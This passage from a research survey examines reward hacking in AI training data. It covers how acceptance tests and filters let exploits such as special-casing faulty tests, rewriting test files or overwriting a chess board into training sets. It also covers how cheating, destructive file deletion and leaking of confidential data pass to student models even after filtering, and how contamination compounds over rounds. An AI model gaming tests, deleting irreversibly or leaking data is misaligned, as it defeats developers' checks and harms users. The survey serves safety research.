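| Honest solutions before filtering | 882 | 49 |
| Honest solutions after filtering | 864 | 34 |
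| Exploits before and after | 20 → 2 | 20 → 2 |
| Contamination rate before and after | 2.2% → 0.2% | 29% → 5.5% |

The filter removes only 3.5% of all honest solutions but almost a third of the honest solutions to hard prompts. As a result, the share of honest solutions that come from hard prompts falls from 5.3% to 3.8%.

Even a filter that makes mistakes equally often on all prompts can have this effect, because hard prompts have fewer accepted outputs. If the filter wrongly flags 30% of honest solutions, a prompt with only one honest solution has a 30% chance of losing it. A prompt with eight has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of losing them all, provided the errors are independent. If the developer then keeps one output per prompt, nearly all the easy prompts stay in the dataset, but many hard ones drop out.

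Rejection sampling already tends to put more weight on difficult problems, where accepted outputs are more likely to be exploits and a filter's mistakes do more harm. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), for example, describes a method that excludes problems the model never solves and limits the number of problems it always solves. S1-VL's developers collected 60,000 correct solutions to problems that their model had solved in fewer than four of ten attempts.

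Some filters favour hard tasks instead. OffSeeker's developers drop runs shorter than 8,192 tokens because these usually come from tasks that are too simple. TRACE is more likely to flag honest solutions to easy problems, since the model may know the answer before it has reasoned for long. Combining these filters with ones that favour easy tasks could balance the data, but it could also leave mostly medium-difficulty problems.

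When exploits are rare, most of the examples a filter flags will be honest solutions. Countdown-Code's SFT data had nearly 190 exploits among 15,599 examples. A filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest solutions would flag about 940 examples, of which roughly 770 would be honest. Deleting all 940 would cut contamination from 1.2% to 0.13%. Having people check them instead would keep the honest ones and take far less work than reading the whole dataset. If 940 is too many to check, reviewers can start with the flagged solutions to hard prompts, where honest examples are hardest to replace.

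## What filtered data can still pass on

In Countdown-Code, removing every exploit from the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero, even after further RL. In other experiments, models trained on data with no visible misbehaviour still became more likely to misbehave. The remaining outputs may have contained reasoning about cheating, or subtle statistical traces of the model that wrote them.

### A training set of honest solutions

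In 2025, researchers tried to make GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, cheat more by training it only on honest work. They gave it short Python problems, each with one wrong test case among the correct ones. One test, for example, expected the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A correct function fails this test, so the model can pass every test only by special-casing, that is, by adding code that returns the wrong value for that input. The researchers counted any special-cased solution as an exploit.

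The researchers generated the data with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and warned that it would not be rewarded otherwise. With this prompt, 28% of the model's solutions were exploits. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, used a language model judge to select honest ones, and discarded any remaining exploits. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 examples that were left, with the system prompt deleted so that the model appeared to be answering an ordinary request.

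The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, even though its training examples were honest. In a control run, the researchers left the system prompt that had produced those examples in the training data, and the fine-tuned model cheated less than the original.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions with the prompt removed. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hacking rates, cheated less. In every model, deleting the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it.

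### Honest answers after reasoning about cheating

The most natural explanation is that the filter checked only the final code, while SFT also trained the model on the reasoning before it. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a comment that one was wrong. In the example about finding the minimum of three numbers, the model considered adding a condition to satisfy the faulty test, then wrote a correct function.

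For a problem x, reasoning c and answer a, SFT raises

log π(c, a | x) = log π(c | x) + log π(a | x, c)

The first term makes the model more likely to reason about passing tests, and the second makes it more likely to answer honestly after such reasoning. Cheating increases overall if the first effect outweighs the second. The invented figures below show how the same data could have opposite effects on two models.

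| Model | Reasons about passing tests | Cheats after such reasoning | Cheats otherwise | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely cheats, before SFT | 10% | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Same model, after SFT | 40% | 30% | 1% | 12.6% |
| Often cheats, before SFT | 90% | 60% | 2% | 54.2% |
| Same model, after SFT | 40% | 45% | 1% | 18.6% |

This would explain the rise in GPT-4o and the fall in GPT-4.1. It could also explain the control run, because a model that sees the prompt during training can learn to reason this way only when asked.

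GPT-4o-mini's outputs may also have contained a hidden statistical signal that only closely related models can pick up. The researchers argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, since the data also affected other models. That argument assumes that the OpenAI models do not share a starting point, which outsiders cannot check. The researchers think the signal may still have contributed, because the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

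Training on the code without the reasoning would help separate the two explanations. If cheating still rose, reasoning about tests could not be the only cause. The researchers agreed that this test would be informative, but they had not run it.

### Objections to the experiment

One critic suggested that the judge might have missed some exploits. The researchers replied that the dataset was small enough to check by hand. They had read many examples, searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three exploits the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge, where the model picked either an honest or a special-cased solution.

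Other critics found the result unsurprising. Developers already use prompt distillation, in which they generate outputs with a helpful prompt and then train the model on those outputs without the prompt. The model learns to behave as if the prompt were always there. The critics argued that a prompt that encourages cheating should work the same way. The researchers accepted the comparison, but had not expected the effect to outweigh training in which every answer was honest.

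The researchers also reported that training on honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on exploits alone. A critic pointed out that the ordinary training kept the prompt, which teaches a model to cheat when told to. That makes the ordinary training a weak benchmark for how much a model cheats unprompted.

The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today, since developers have little reason to ask for exploits and then hide the request. They worry more broadly that any training that leads a model to reason more about cheating might make it cheat more, however accurately developers label the outcomes.

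### Learning a preference from numbers

The hidden-signal explanation draws on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard outputs containing anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the system prompt, and ask for its favourite animal. The student sometimes says cats, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

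*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that students in the original work also inherited misalignment from their teacher through numbers, code or chains of thought. Transfer failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a small "teacher" network learns to recognise handwritten digits. The teacher also has extra outputs that play no part in its training. A student network with the same starting weights learns to reproduce only these extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student can then recognise digits without having seen any during training, because the extra outputs depend on the same internal layers that the teacher used for the digits.

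A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after a small amount of training. On any input x, the teacher's output is approximately

f(x; θ₀) + JΔ

where J describes how the output changes with each weight. If the student starts at θ₀ and minimises half the squared difference from the teacher's output, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

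Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher on its first step, and it moves closer whenever the teacher's change affects the output at all. This holds even when the input is unrelated to what the teacher learned. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, it has a different J and the overlap can be negative.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof covers a step near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned. A teacher that has moved further from that point sends a stronger signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of what the teacher learned. A long RL run could take a checkpoint well outside the range where the approximation holds.

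### What carries the signal in a language model

A teacher model's traits may pass to a student through only a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the transfer to "divergence tokens", which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer. A developer checking a list of numbers in the training data would have no reason to suspect these tokens.

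In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activity. Fine-tuning a student on the prompted teacher's outputs gives the student a similar direction. When the researchers kept the prompt but removed the direction while the teacher wrote its data, almost none of the preference transferred. The prompt that encouraged GPT-4o-mini to pass tests may have worked in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

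Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the prompt. A student model that learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

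Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters, even between models with different starting weights. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, and the median gain among them was 0.8 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but in this setting a shared start made a large difference.

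Rewriting the data may not reliably remove the signal either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling or paraphrasing destroys it, but other work from 2026 found that some traits survived a full paraphrase and even passed between model families. DeepSeek had a model rewrite R1-Zero's outputs, which might have weakened any hidden signal in them. However, the rewriter came from the same base model, so it could have added its own signal.

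### Hidden transfer of cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tendency to cheat, which is much more complex than a preference for cats, could transfer through numbers. They used a chess environment that a model can win only by hacking, for instance by overwriting the board. They steered a teacher until it tried to hack in every game, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these sequences from the same base model hacked in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers hacked in at most 7.3%.

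These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the numbers it wrote. Ordinary SFT transferred less in the team's other tests. In one, the researchers trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students that learned from its probabilities over 90,000 number sequences answered such prompts in French 23.5% of the time. A student trained with ordinary SFT on 4.5 million sequences peaked at 17.0%.

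On-policy distillation, which replaced an RL stage in DeepSeek-V4, also uses the teacher's probabilities. Askin and colleagues found that this method transferred misalignment more strongly than SFT did, even though the student wrote all the text.

### Agent runs with the harmful steps removed

Two studies tested filtering on agents that use tools. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes a teacher model that was fine-tuned to delete files and accounts, then given tasks that never called for deletion. The researchers discarded every run that contained a word such as "remove" or "purge" or that named a destructive tool, and trained a student from the same starting model on the remaining runs. When a task allowed either a destructive or a reversible action, the student chose the destructive one first 35.5% of the time, compared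 with 1.2% for the starting model before this training.

The result ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. Part of the effect came from distillation in general, because a student whose teacher was trained on reversible actions also changed. In a more realistic test where agents could investigate before acting, that general effect vanished, but the effect of the deletion teacher remained. That teacher's student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model.

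*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) used different model families. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 agent runs that included harmful actions, such as slowing down another program without permission. Dixit fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these runs and tested whether it would leak confidential information in an unrelated scenario. The model leaked it 24.9% of the time, and 24.6% of the time when Gemini removed the harmful steps before fine-tuning.

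However, training on runs that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start also raised leaking, from the untrained model's 4.6% to 15.5%. More than half of the increase therefore occurred without any harmful intent in the data. The remaining nine points may come from traces that the harmful version left in the order or choice of the other steps. Dixit measured leaking with a single prompt, so the size of the difference could change with other wording.

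Askin and colleagues cite a related result from a production setting, where MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that filtering out the reward-hacking episodes did not remove the misalignment that followed. This result concerns misaligned behaviour more broadly, not whether a model relearns the original exploit.

### Where filtering was enough

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found no sign that perfectly filtered data passed on cheating. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on long coding runs by frontier models. A language model judge found exploits in half of the runs. After they removed all of those runs, the trained model cheated in fewer than about 5% of 99 new tasks. When told to cheat, it did so in about 30%, the same as before training. The researchers trained one model per method, so they could have missed a small increase.

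The table compares this result with the others.

| Experiment | Student shares the generator's starting model | What pushed the generator to misbehave | Result after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions | Yes | A prompt, later deleted | More cheating |
| Dang and colleagues | Yes | Fine-tuning | Destructive first choice in 35.5% of trials |
| Dixit | No | Instructions | Leaking almost unchanged |
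| Khalifa and colleagues | No | Nothing beyond the ordinary task prompt | Cheating near zero |
| Ward and colleagues | No | A prompt, for the exploits | Cheating about the same as before training |

The starting model cannot explain the whole difference in results, since Dixit's filter failed across model families. How the researchers produced the examples left after filtering may matter more. In the first three experiments, those examples came from a model that had been pushed toward the bad behaviour. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini received only the ordinary task prompt, so its honest solutions may have contained little that could pass on the behaviour.

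The studies also differed in how much they removed. Dixit removed individual steps and kept the rest of each run, whereas Khalifa's and Ward's teams removed whole outputs, including the reasoning and preparation that led to an exploit. But removing everything is not always enough, as Dang and colleagues found when they discarded whole runs.

Training on perfectly filtered data added no cheating in Ward's experiment, but the model remained as willing to cheat on request as it had been before. Ward and colleagues reduced that willingness with another method, GRAFT, which adds two small sets of neurons to the model. Examples flagged as exploits could update only one set, which the researchers deleted after training. Although they had flagged only a fifth of the exploits, the resulting model cheated on none of the 99 tasks, even when told to. They acknowledge that refusing instructions is not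 always desirable, but the result suggests that labelling known exploits and training on them can be more useful than deleting them.

### A checkpoint that teaches its own base

When SFT restarts from the base model, the new model shares a starting point with the RL checkpoint that wrote its training data. This happens in DeepSeek-R1's pipeline, where Dev2 and Dev3 both descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Such a restart appears to meet one of the main conditions for subliminal learning. Even if every exploit is deleted from the data, the new model might not be as clean as one that had never learned from the checkpoint's outputs. The smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on the same data should be less exposed because they start from different base models.

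The effect could be weaker in ordinary rejection sampling than in these experiments, because the data is much more varied than lists of numbers and the checkpoint may have moved far from the base during RL. But the dataset can also be very large, and the remaining outputs often concern the same kind of task as the exploits. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that both of these factors could strengthen transfer, but they did not test either.

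In the GPT-4o-mini control run, which kept the original prompt, training the model on its own honest solutions reduced cheating. This is somewhat reassuring, because the setup is close to ordinary rejection sampling in which SFT continues from the same weights. But the result doesn't show what happens when a clean base model is fine-tuned on outputs from a checkpoint that cheats.

The control also suggests that developers who use special prompts to generate data would reduce the risk of spreading the prompted behavior by keeping the prompt with each example or generating new answers without it. In the goblin case, for example, a word filter could remove every mention of creatures from answers written under the Nerdy prompt. If the developer then deleted the prompt, the remaining answers could still teach the model to be playful everywhere, and a playful model might start mentioning creatures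 again.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models to match what they would have written with a harmless cue, such as "Excellent", added to the prompt. The models at first refused harmful requests or answered them safely, but gradually became more willing to comply. Randomly generated harmless requests did not have this effect.

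A direct test of self-training would start with two RL checkpoints from the same base model, one that exploits its reward and one trained without the loophole. Researchers would remove every exploit from both sets of outputs, match the remaining examples by task and length, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each set. If the copy trained on the exploiting checkpoint's outputs cheated more, the filtered data must have passed something on. Repeating the test with a student model from another family, and again with the reasoning removed from the data, would help show whether the cause was a hidden signal or the content of the text.

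## How fast contamination grows over repeated rounds

When developers train each model on accepted outputs from the one before, a small contamination rate can grow, shrink or stay about the same, depending on how much each round multiplies the odds of an exploit. This multiplier rarely stays constant, because the model, its exploits and sometimes the acceptance test change between rounds.

### The odds after several rounds

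Suppose that exploits make up a share h₀ of a model's outputs, and that each new model cheats exactly as often as its training data does. Each round then multiplies the odds of an exploit by the two factors given earlier, one for the acceptance test and one for the filter:

k = (a_x/a_c) × (1 − r)/(1 − f)

As before, a_x and a_c are the shares of exploits and other outputs that pass the test, and r and f are the shares of each that the filter removes. After n rounds the odds are

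h₀/(1 − h₀) × kⁿ

Contamination grows if k is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The table starts from 1% contamination. It assumes that exploits are three times as likely to pass as other outputs and that the filter removes nothing by mistake.

| Round | No filter (k = 3) | Filter catches 50% (k = 1.5) | Filter catches 80% (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.60% |
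| 2 | 8.3% | 2.2% | 0.36% |
| 3 | 21% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 4 | 45% | 4.9% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 71% | 7.1% | 0.08% |

A filter that catches half the exploits only delays the problem. Exploits would still become the majority in the twelfth round.

To stop the growth in this example, the filter has to catch more than two thirds of the exploits. If it catches 70%, k is 0.9 and contamination slowly shrinks. But if it also wrongly removes 20% of the other outputs, k rises to 1.125 and contamination grows.

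The threshold also varies between prompts. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, exploits always passed, while honest attempts passed 90% of the time on easy prompts and 5% on hard ones. To stop the growth, a filter would have to catch more than 10% of the exploits on the easy prompts and more than 95% on the hard ones. The same filter could therefore shrink contamination on most prompts while letting it grow quickly on the hardest ones.

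### Why the multiplier changes between rounds

For k to stay at 3, the model must keep producing wrong outputs. Suppose that 1% of its outputs are exploits, 33% are correct and 66% are wrong, and that the test rejects only the wrong ones. Exploits then make up 2.9% of the accepted data. If a model trained on this data reproduced it perfectly, it would produce no wrong outputs, so the test would reject nothing in the next round and contamination would stay at 2.9%.

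Real student models still fail on new problems, but they usually improve. If the honest pass rate rose from 33% to 45%, 60%, 75% and 85% over five rounds, contamination would reach 15% instead of 71%. Developers who replace solved problems with harder ones keep the honest pass rate low, which lets contamination keep growing.

Student models also don't cheat at exactly the rate in their training data. The Countdown-Code models almost never cheated before RL, while GPT-4o-mini cheated more after training on only honest solutions.

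RL between rounds also changes the odds that an output is an exploit. An RL stage that raises exploits from 1% to 80% of outputs, roughly as in Countdown-Code, multiplies those odds by almost 400. A filter would have to catch more than 99.7% of the exploits to undo that growth, even if the next acceptance test passed exploits and other outputs at the same rate.

RL doesn't always amplify exploits. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, explain why using a very small model that answers 64 multiplication questions. For each question, their verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer and measured the share of accepted outputs that were wrong, averaged over questions. This share was about 13% before RL. After GRPO, it fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one question, and rose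 by 66 points when one wrong answer worked on all of them.

The difference arises because the model uses the same weights for every question. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one question, that answer becomes more likely on all of them, and when the verifier rejects it, the answer becomes less likely on all of them. When the researchers gave each question its own copy of the model, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

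Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that this could reconcile two earlier results. RL amplified the hack of rewriting the test file, which works on every Countdown-Code puzzle. In Zhang's experiment, the weak tests differed from problem to problem, and the share of wrong programs among accepted rollouts did not grow. Li, Pandey and Chen have not tested this explanation on large models, and in their own experiments the direction of change sometimes depended on the learning rate.

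Exploits can also change form. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes RL runs in which two small models could rewrite the tests for their own code. In the first ten or so steps, they often wrote new tests that their solutions failed. This earned little reward, so they went back to trying to solve the problems. After about step 25 they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed, and this exploit came to dominate training. A filter built from the early attempts might miss the later version, so it would catch a smaller share of hacked outputs as they became more common.

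A fixed judge may also become less reliable as the model improves. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to check solutions to grade-school maths problems without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. The study compared models of different sizes, not successive versions of one model, but a judge could also accept a larger share of a single model's wrong solutions as that model improves over several rounds.

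### What experiments over several rounds have found

In 2024, researchers tested whether repeated selection could make a model cheat more without outside examples. They put GPT-3.5 Turbo through 15 rounds of expert iteration on four sets of multiple-choice questions that rewarded bad behaviour. One set rewarded agreeing with the user's opinion, and another showed how many points the grader would supposedly give each option. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each of 100 questions per set, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each question.

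The model then cheated 2.6 times as often, on average, on four sets of questions it had not trained on. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on a task about hiding a complaint from an email user to 19 points on one about choosing code that passes faulty tests. The model's reasoning also more often included references to how its answers would be evaluated.

A 2.6-fold increase spread evenly over 15 rounds is only about 7% per round, compounded. But that increase measures transfer to new tasks, and contamination on the training tasks could grow faster. Unlike ordinary training, the experiment also rewarded cheating on every training question. In related tests, fine-tuning on honest answers also increased cheating in most settings, so the exploits may not account for the whole increase.

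A more recent experiment roughly measures how accepted outputs change over several rounds. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write complete video games from short descriptions. In each of three rounds, they kept the games that launched without errors, added them to 111 reference games, and fine-tuned again from the base model. A separate judge, not used in training, assessed whether the games also matched their descriptions. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming they describe comparable samples.

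| Model | Launches | Launches and matches description | Share of launching games that do not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 8.8% | 5.0% | 43% |
| Round 1 | 13.6% | 7.4% | 46% |
| Round 2 | 30.9% | 12.4% | 60% |
| Round 3 | 42.2% | 14.4% | 66% |

The training clearly helped, since the model nearly tripled its output of good games. But games that launched without matching their descriptions increased faster, so the odds that a launching game was a mismatch rose about 2.5-fold. This is expected when the acceptance test checks only part of the task. Many of the mismatched games may be honest but incomplete attempts, so the figures do not measure deliberate cheating.

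The researchers also repeated the first round with a much weaker test, which accepted 887 of 888 games. Most of the games it added to the data were broken, and the resulting model did no better than the one before self-training. The reference games remained in the data, which may explain why the model did not get worse.

Zhou and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in training data for programming problems. Training raised the share of new problems solved by 7.4 percentage points when all the solutions were correct and by 3.6 when half were. In a separate test, replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with wrong ones lowered performance by 1.6 points. Discarding three quarters of the correct solutions had almost no effect, because the researchers had sampled enough other correct solutions to replace them. If undetected exploits had been among the replacements, discarding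 honest solutions would have increased contamination.

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) eliminated verifier errors by using a small text-editing language in which a program can check every solution exactly. The share of easier tasks the model could solve in eight attempts rose by 6.4 percentage points in the first round and 2.3 in the second. With 64 attempts, however, the original model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four training runs. The training rounds increased how often the model found solutions it could already reach, but did not help it find new ones. If exploits behave similarly, repeated SFT would mainly make the exploits a model already produces occasionally more frequent, and new ones would be more likely to come from RL.

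Developers may not notice when repeated fine-tuning goes wrong. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's corrections of answers that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. Throughout the run, GPT-4o-mini rated about 3% of the answers the system delivered as wrong, but 14% to 32% actually were, and the training made the model worse. This was a single run, but ordinary variation between runs would not easily explain such a large gap.

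### What selection converges to

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse repeated selection mathematically. In their model, someone chooses one of K outputs, favouring those with a higher score r(x), and the next model learns to reproduce the chosen outputs. When K is large, each round changes the probability of an output x to approximately

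pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x)·e^r(x)

After t rounds, selection has multiplied the original probability of an output x by a factor proportional to e^(t·r(x)), where r(x) is the selector's score. If the selector scores an exploit 0.5 higher than an honest answer, each round multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the honest answer by 1.65, and ten rounds multiply them by 148.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score highly on a reward model based on people's preferences, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Fine-tuning on selected outputs for t rounds gives the same result as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t, so each additional round is equivalent to weakening the penalty. A developer who uses only supervised fine-tuning can therefore still end up with a model heavily optimised for a flawed score.

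Ferbach and colleagues prove that if training uses only selected outputs, the model eventually produces only those with the highest score it could initially reach. These outputs keep their original proportions relative to one another. But if a judge scores an exploit even slightly higher than every honest answer, the honest answers eventually disappear.

Selection can also strengthen traits that nobody chose. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly trained an image generator on the generated pictures that a classifier recognised with the most confidence. The score was not meant to favour any type of object, but the classifier was more confident about some types than others, and the generator's pictures became increasingly unbalanced. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the mix of object types stayed roughly even.

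*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple statistical model that estimates unknown numbers θ*. A verifier accepts only data that fits its own slightly wrong estimate, θ_c, closely enough. At first, training on accepted data can improve the model's estimate by removing noise. Over many rounds, though, the model's estimate converges to θ_c, so the gains level off or reverse unless the verifier is unbiased. Making the verifier stricter changes how quickly the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to.

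The selector can also change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that people's preferences drift toward whatever the model produces. Under that assumption, if the model trains only on selected outputs, an output that starts with a large enough advantage can permanently dominate. In the goblin case, for example, users who got used to the creatures might start to rate answers containing them more highly. This example is hypothetical, and OpenAI reports no such change.

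All these proofs simplify how language models learn. Ferbach's proof assumes that the new model can reproduce the selected data exactly. Yi's concerns linear regression, though experiments by Yi and colleagues with an image generator and a small language model agreed with their predictions. The theory predicts the direction of change better than its speed.

### How much outside data prevents takeover

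Adding the same reference data in every round can stop selected outputs from taking over. Ferbach and colleagues show that if the selector chooses one of K outputs and selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, the model can only move a limited distance from the reference data. For example, if K is 4 and selected outputs make up one sixth of the data, the same argument implies that an exploit found in 1% of the reference data can never exceed 2.5% of the model's outputs. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the model converges to the same mixture wherever it starts, even if preferences drift.

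The recursion gives a simpler rule when the outside data contains no exploits. If a share η of the data comes from the model, a rare exploit dies out only if η·k is below 1. With k = 3, at least two thirds of the data would have to come from outside. With half, contamination would grow more slowly and level off at

(η·k − 1)/(k − 1) = 25%

instead of approaching 100%.

The outside data also has to cover the prompts on which the model cheats, so clean conversations would not make up for contaminated coding runs. Outside data is a weaker defence when somebody manipulates the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator against deliberately misleading choices.

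### Continuing, restarting, mixing or repairing the reward

The benefit of restarting from the base model depends on how closely students copy the exploits in their data. The table compares four designs using invented figures. The base and the first model both cheat in 1% of outputs, and k is 3. In the last column, the student's log-odds of cheating are halfway between those of its starting model and those of its data.

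| Design | Contamination after five rounds, exact copying | Same, halfway copying |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the last checkpoint | 71% | 14% |
| Restart from the base each round | 71% | 2.8% |
| Continue, with half the data from a clean outside source | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Continue, with the acceptance test repaired after round 2 (k = 0.6) | 1.9% | 1.4% |

A restart makes no difference with exact copying, but with halfway copying each restart pulls the model back toward the base and keeps the odds of cheating at or below three times their original value. This advantage disappears if the base model already cheats often, and further RL after each restart could outweigh it.

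In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared starting points by running four rounds of RLHF on a model with 410 million parameters. In each round they collected new preferences on the latest model's outputs, trained a new reward model and ran RL again. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges and provided the true reward.

Restarting from the original SFT model each round gave the most reliable results. When training continued from the latest model instead, the model exploited the reward model in the second round and failed to recover, with an average true reward no higher than zero in the last two rounds. Its outputs had become less varied, which left RL fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights worked better than continuing from the latest model, but not as well as a full restart. The drawback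 of restarting is that each round has to relearn what the previous one achieved.

These restarts passed on improved reward models rather than accepted outputs, so the experiment does not show how well restarting works when the fine-tuning data contains exploits. It does show that repairing the reward helps, and that training each new reward model on preferences from all rounds works better than using only the latest ones. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some exploitation of the reward remained after the fourth.

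*Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) reports a similar benefit for agents that search for information. Keeping the reward model fixed during the training loop led to reward hacking. Retraining the reward model on data from the loop substantially reduced the problem, and adding a small amount of real data in the later rounds improved the agent further.

Retraining a judge on the model's latest outputs helps only if the new labels are accurate. If they come from the judge's own verdicts, they can contain the same mistakes. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction to RL that uses only the verifier's records can guarantee fewer exploits without reducing correct outputs. In their experiment with a language model, a correction based on independent audits of some accepted outputs reversed a decline in correctness that the verifier's reward had hidden.

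Independent checks differ in how much work they take and how many errors they prevent. Rajput and colleagues simulated eight rounds with a simple classifier and a verifier that initially missed 76% of the classifier's errors. When the classifier trained only on corrections of rejected answers, 25% of the answers the system delivered were still wrong at the end. Training on accepted answers as well raised this to 30%, still below the 33% without any training. When training used only corrections, auditing a random 40% of the answers lowered the error rate from 25% to 22%, while using four verifiers that missed different errors lowered it from 25% to 14%. The four verifiers required four times as many checks, and real verifiers often miss the same errors.

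Repairs can be more effective if developers first fix exploits that work on many prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs to their multiplication verifier that removed equal numbers of wrongly accepted answers. One removed an answer that worked on every question, and the other removed answers that each worked on only one question. After RL, the first repair left the model 8 percentage points more accurate at one learning rate and 38 points more accurate at a higher one.
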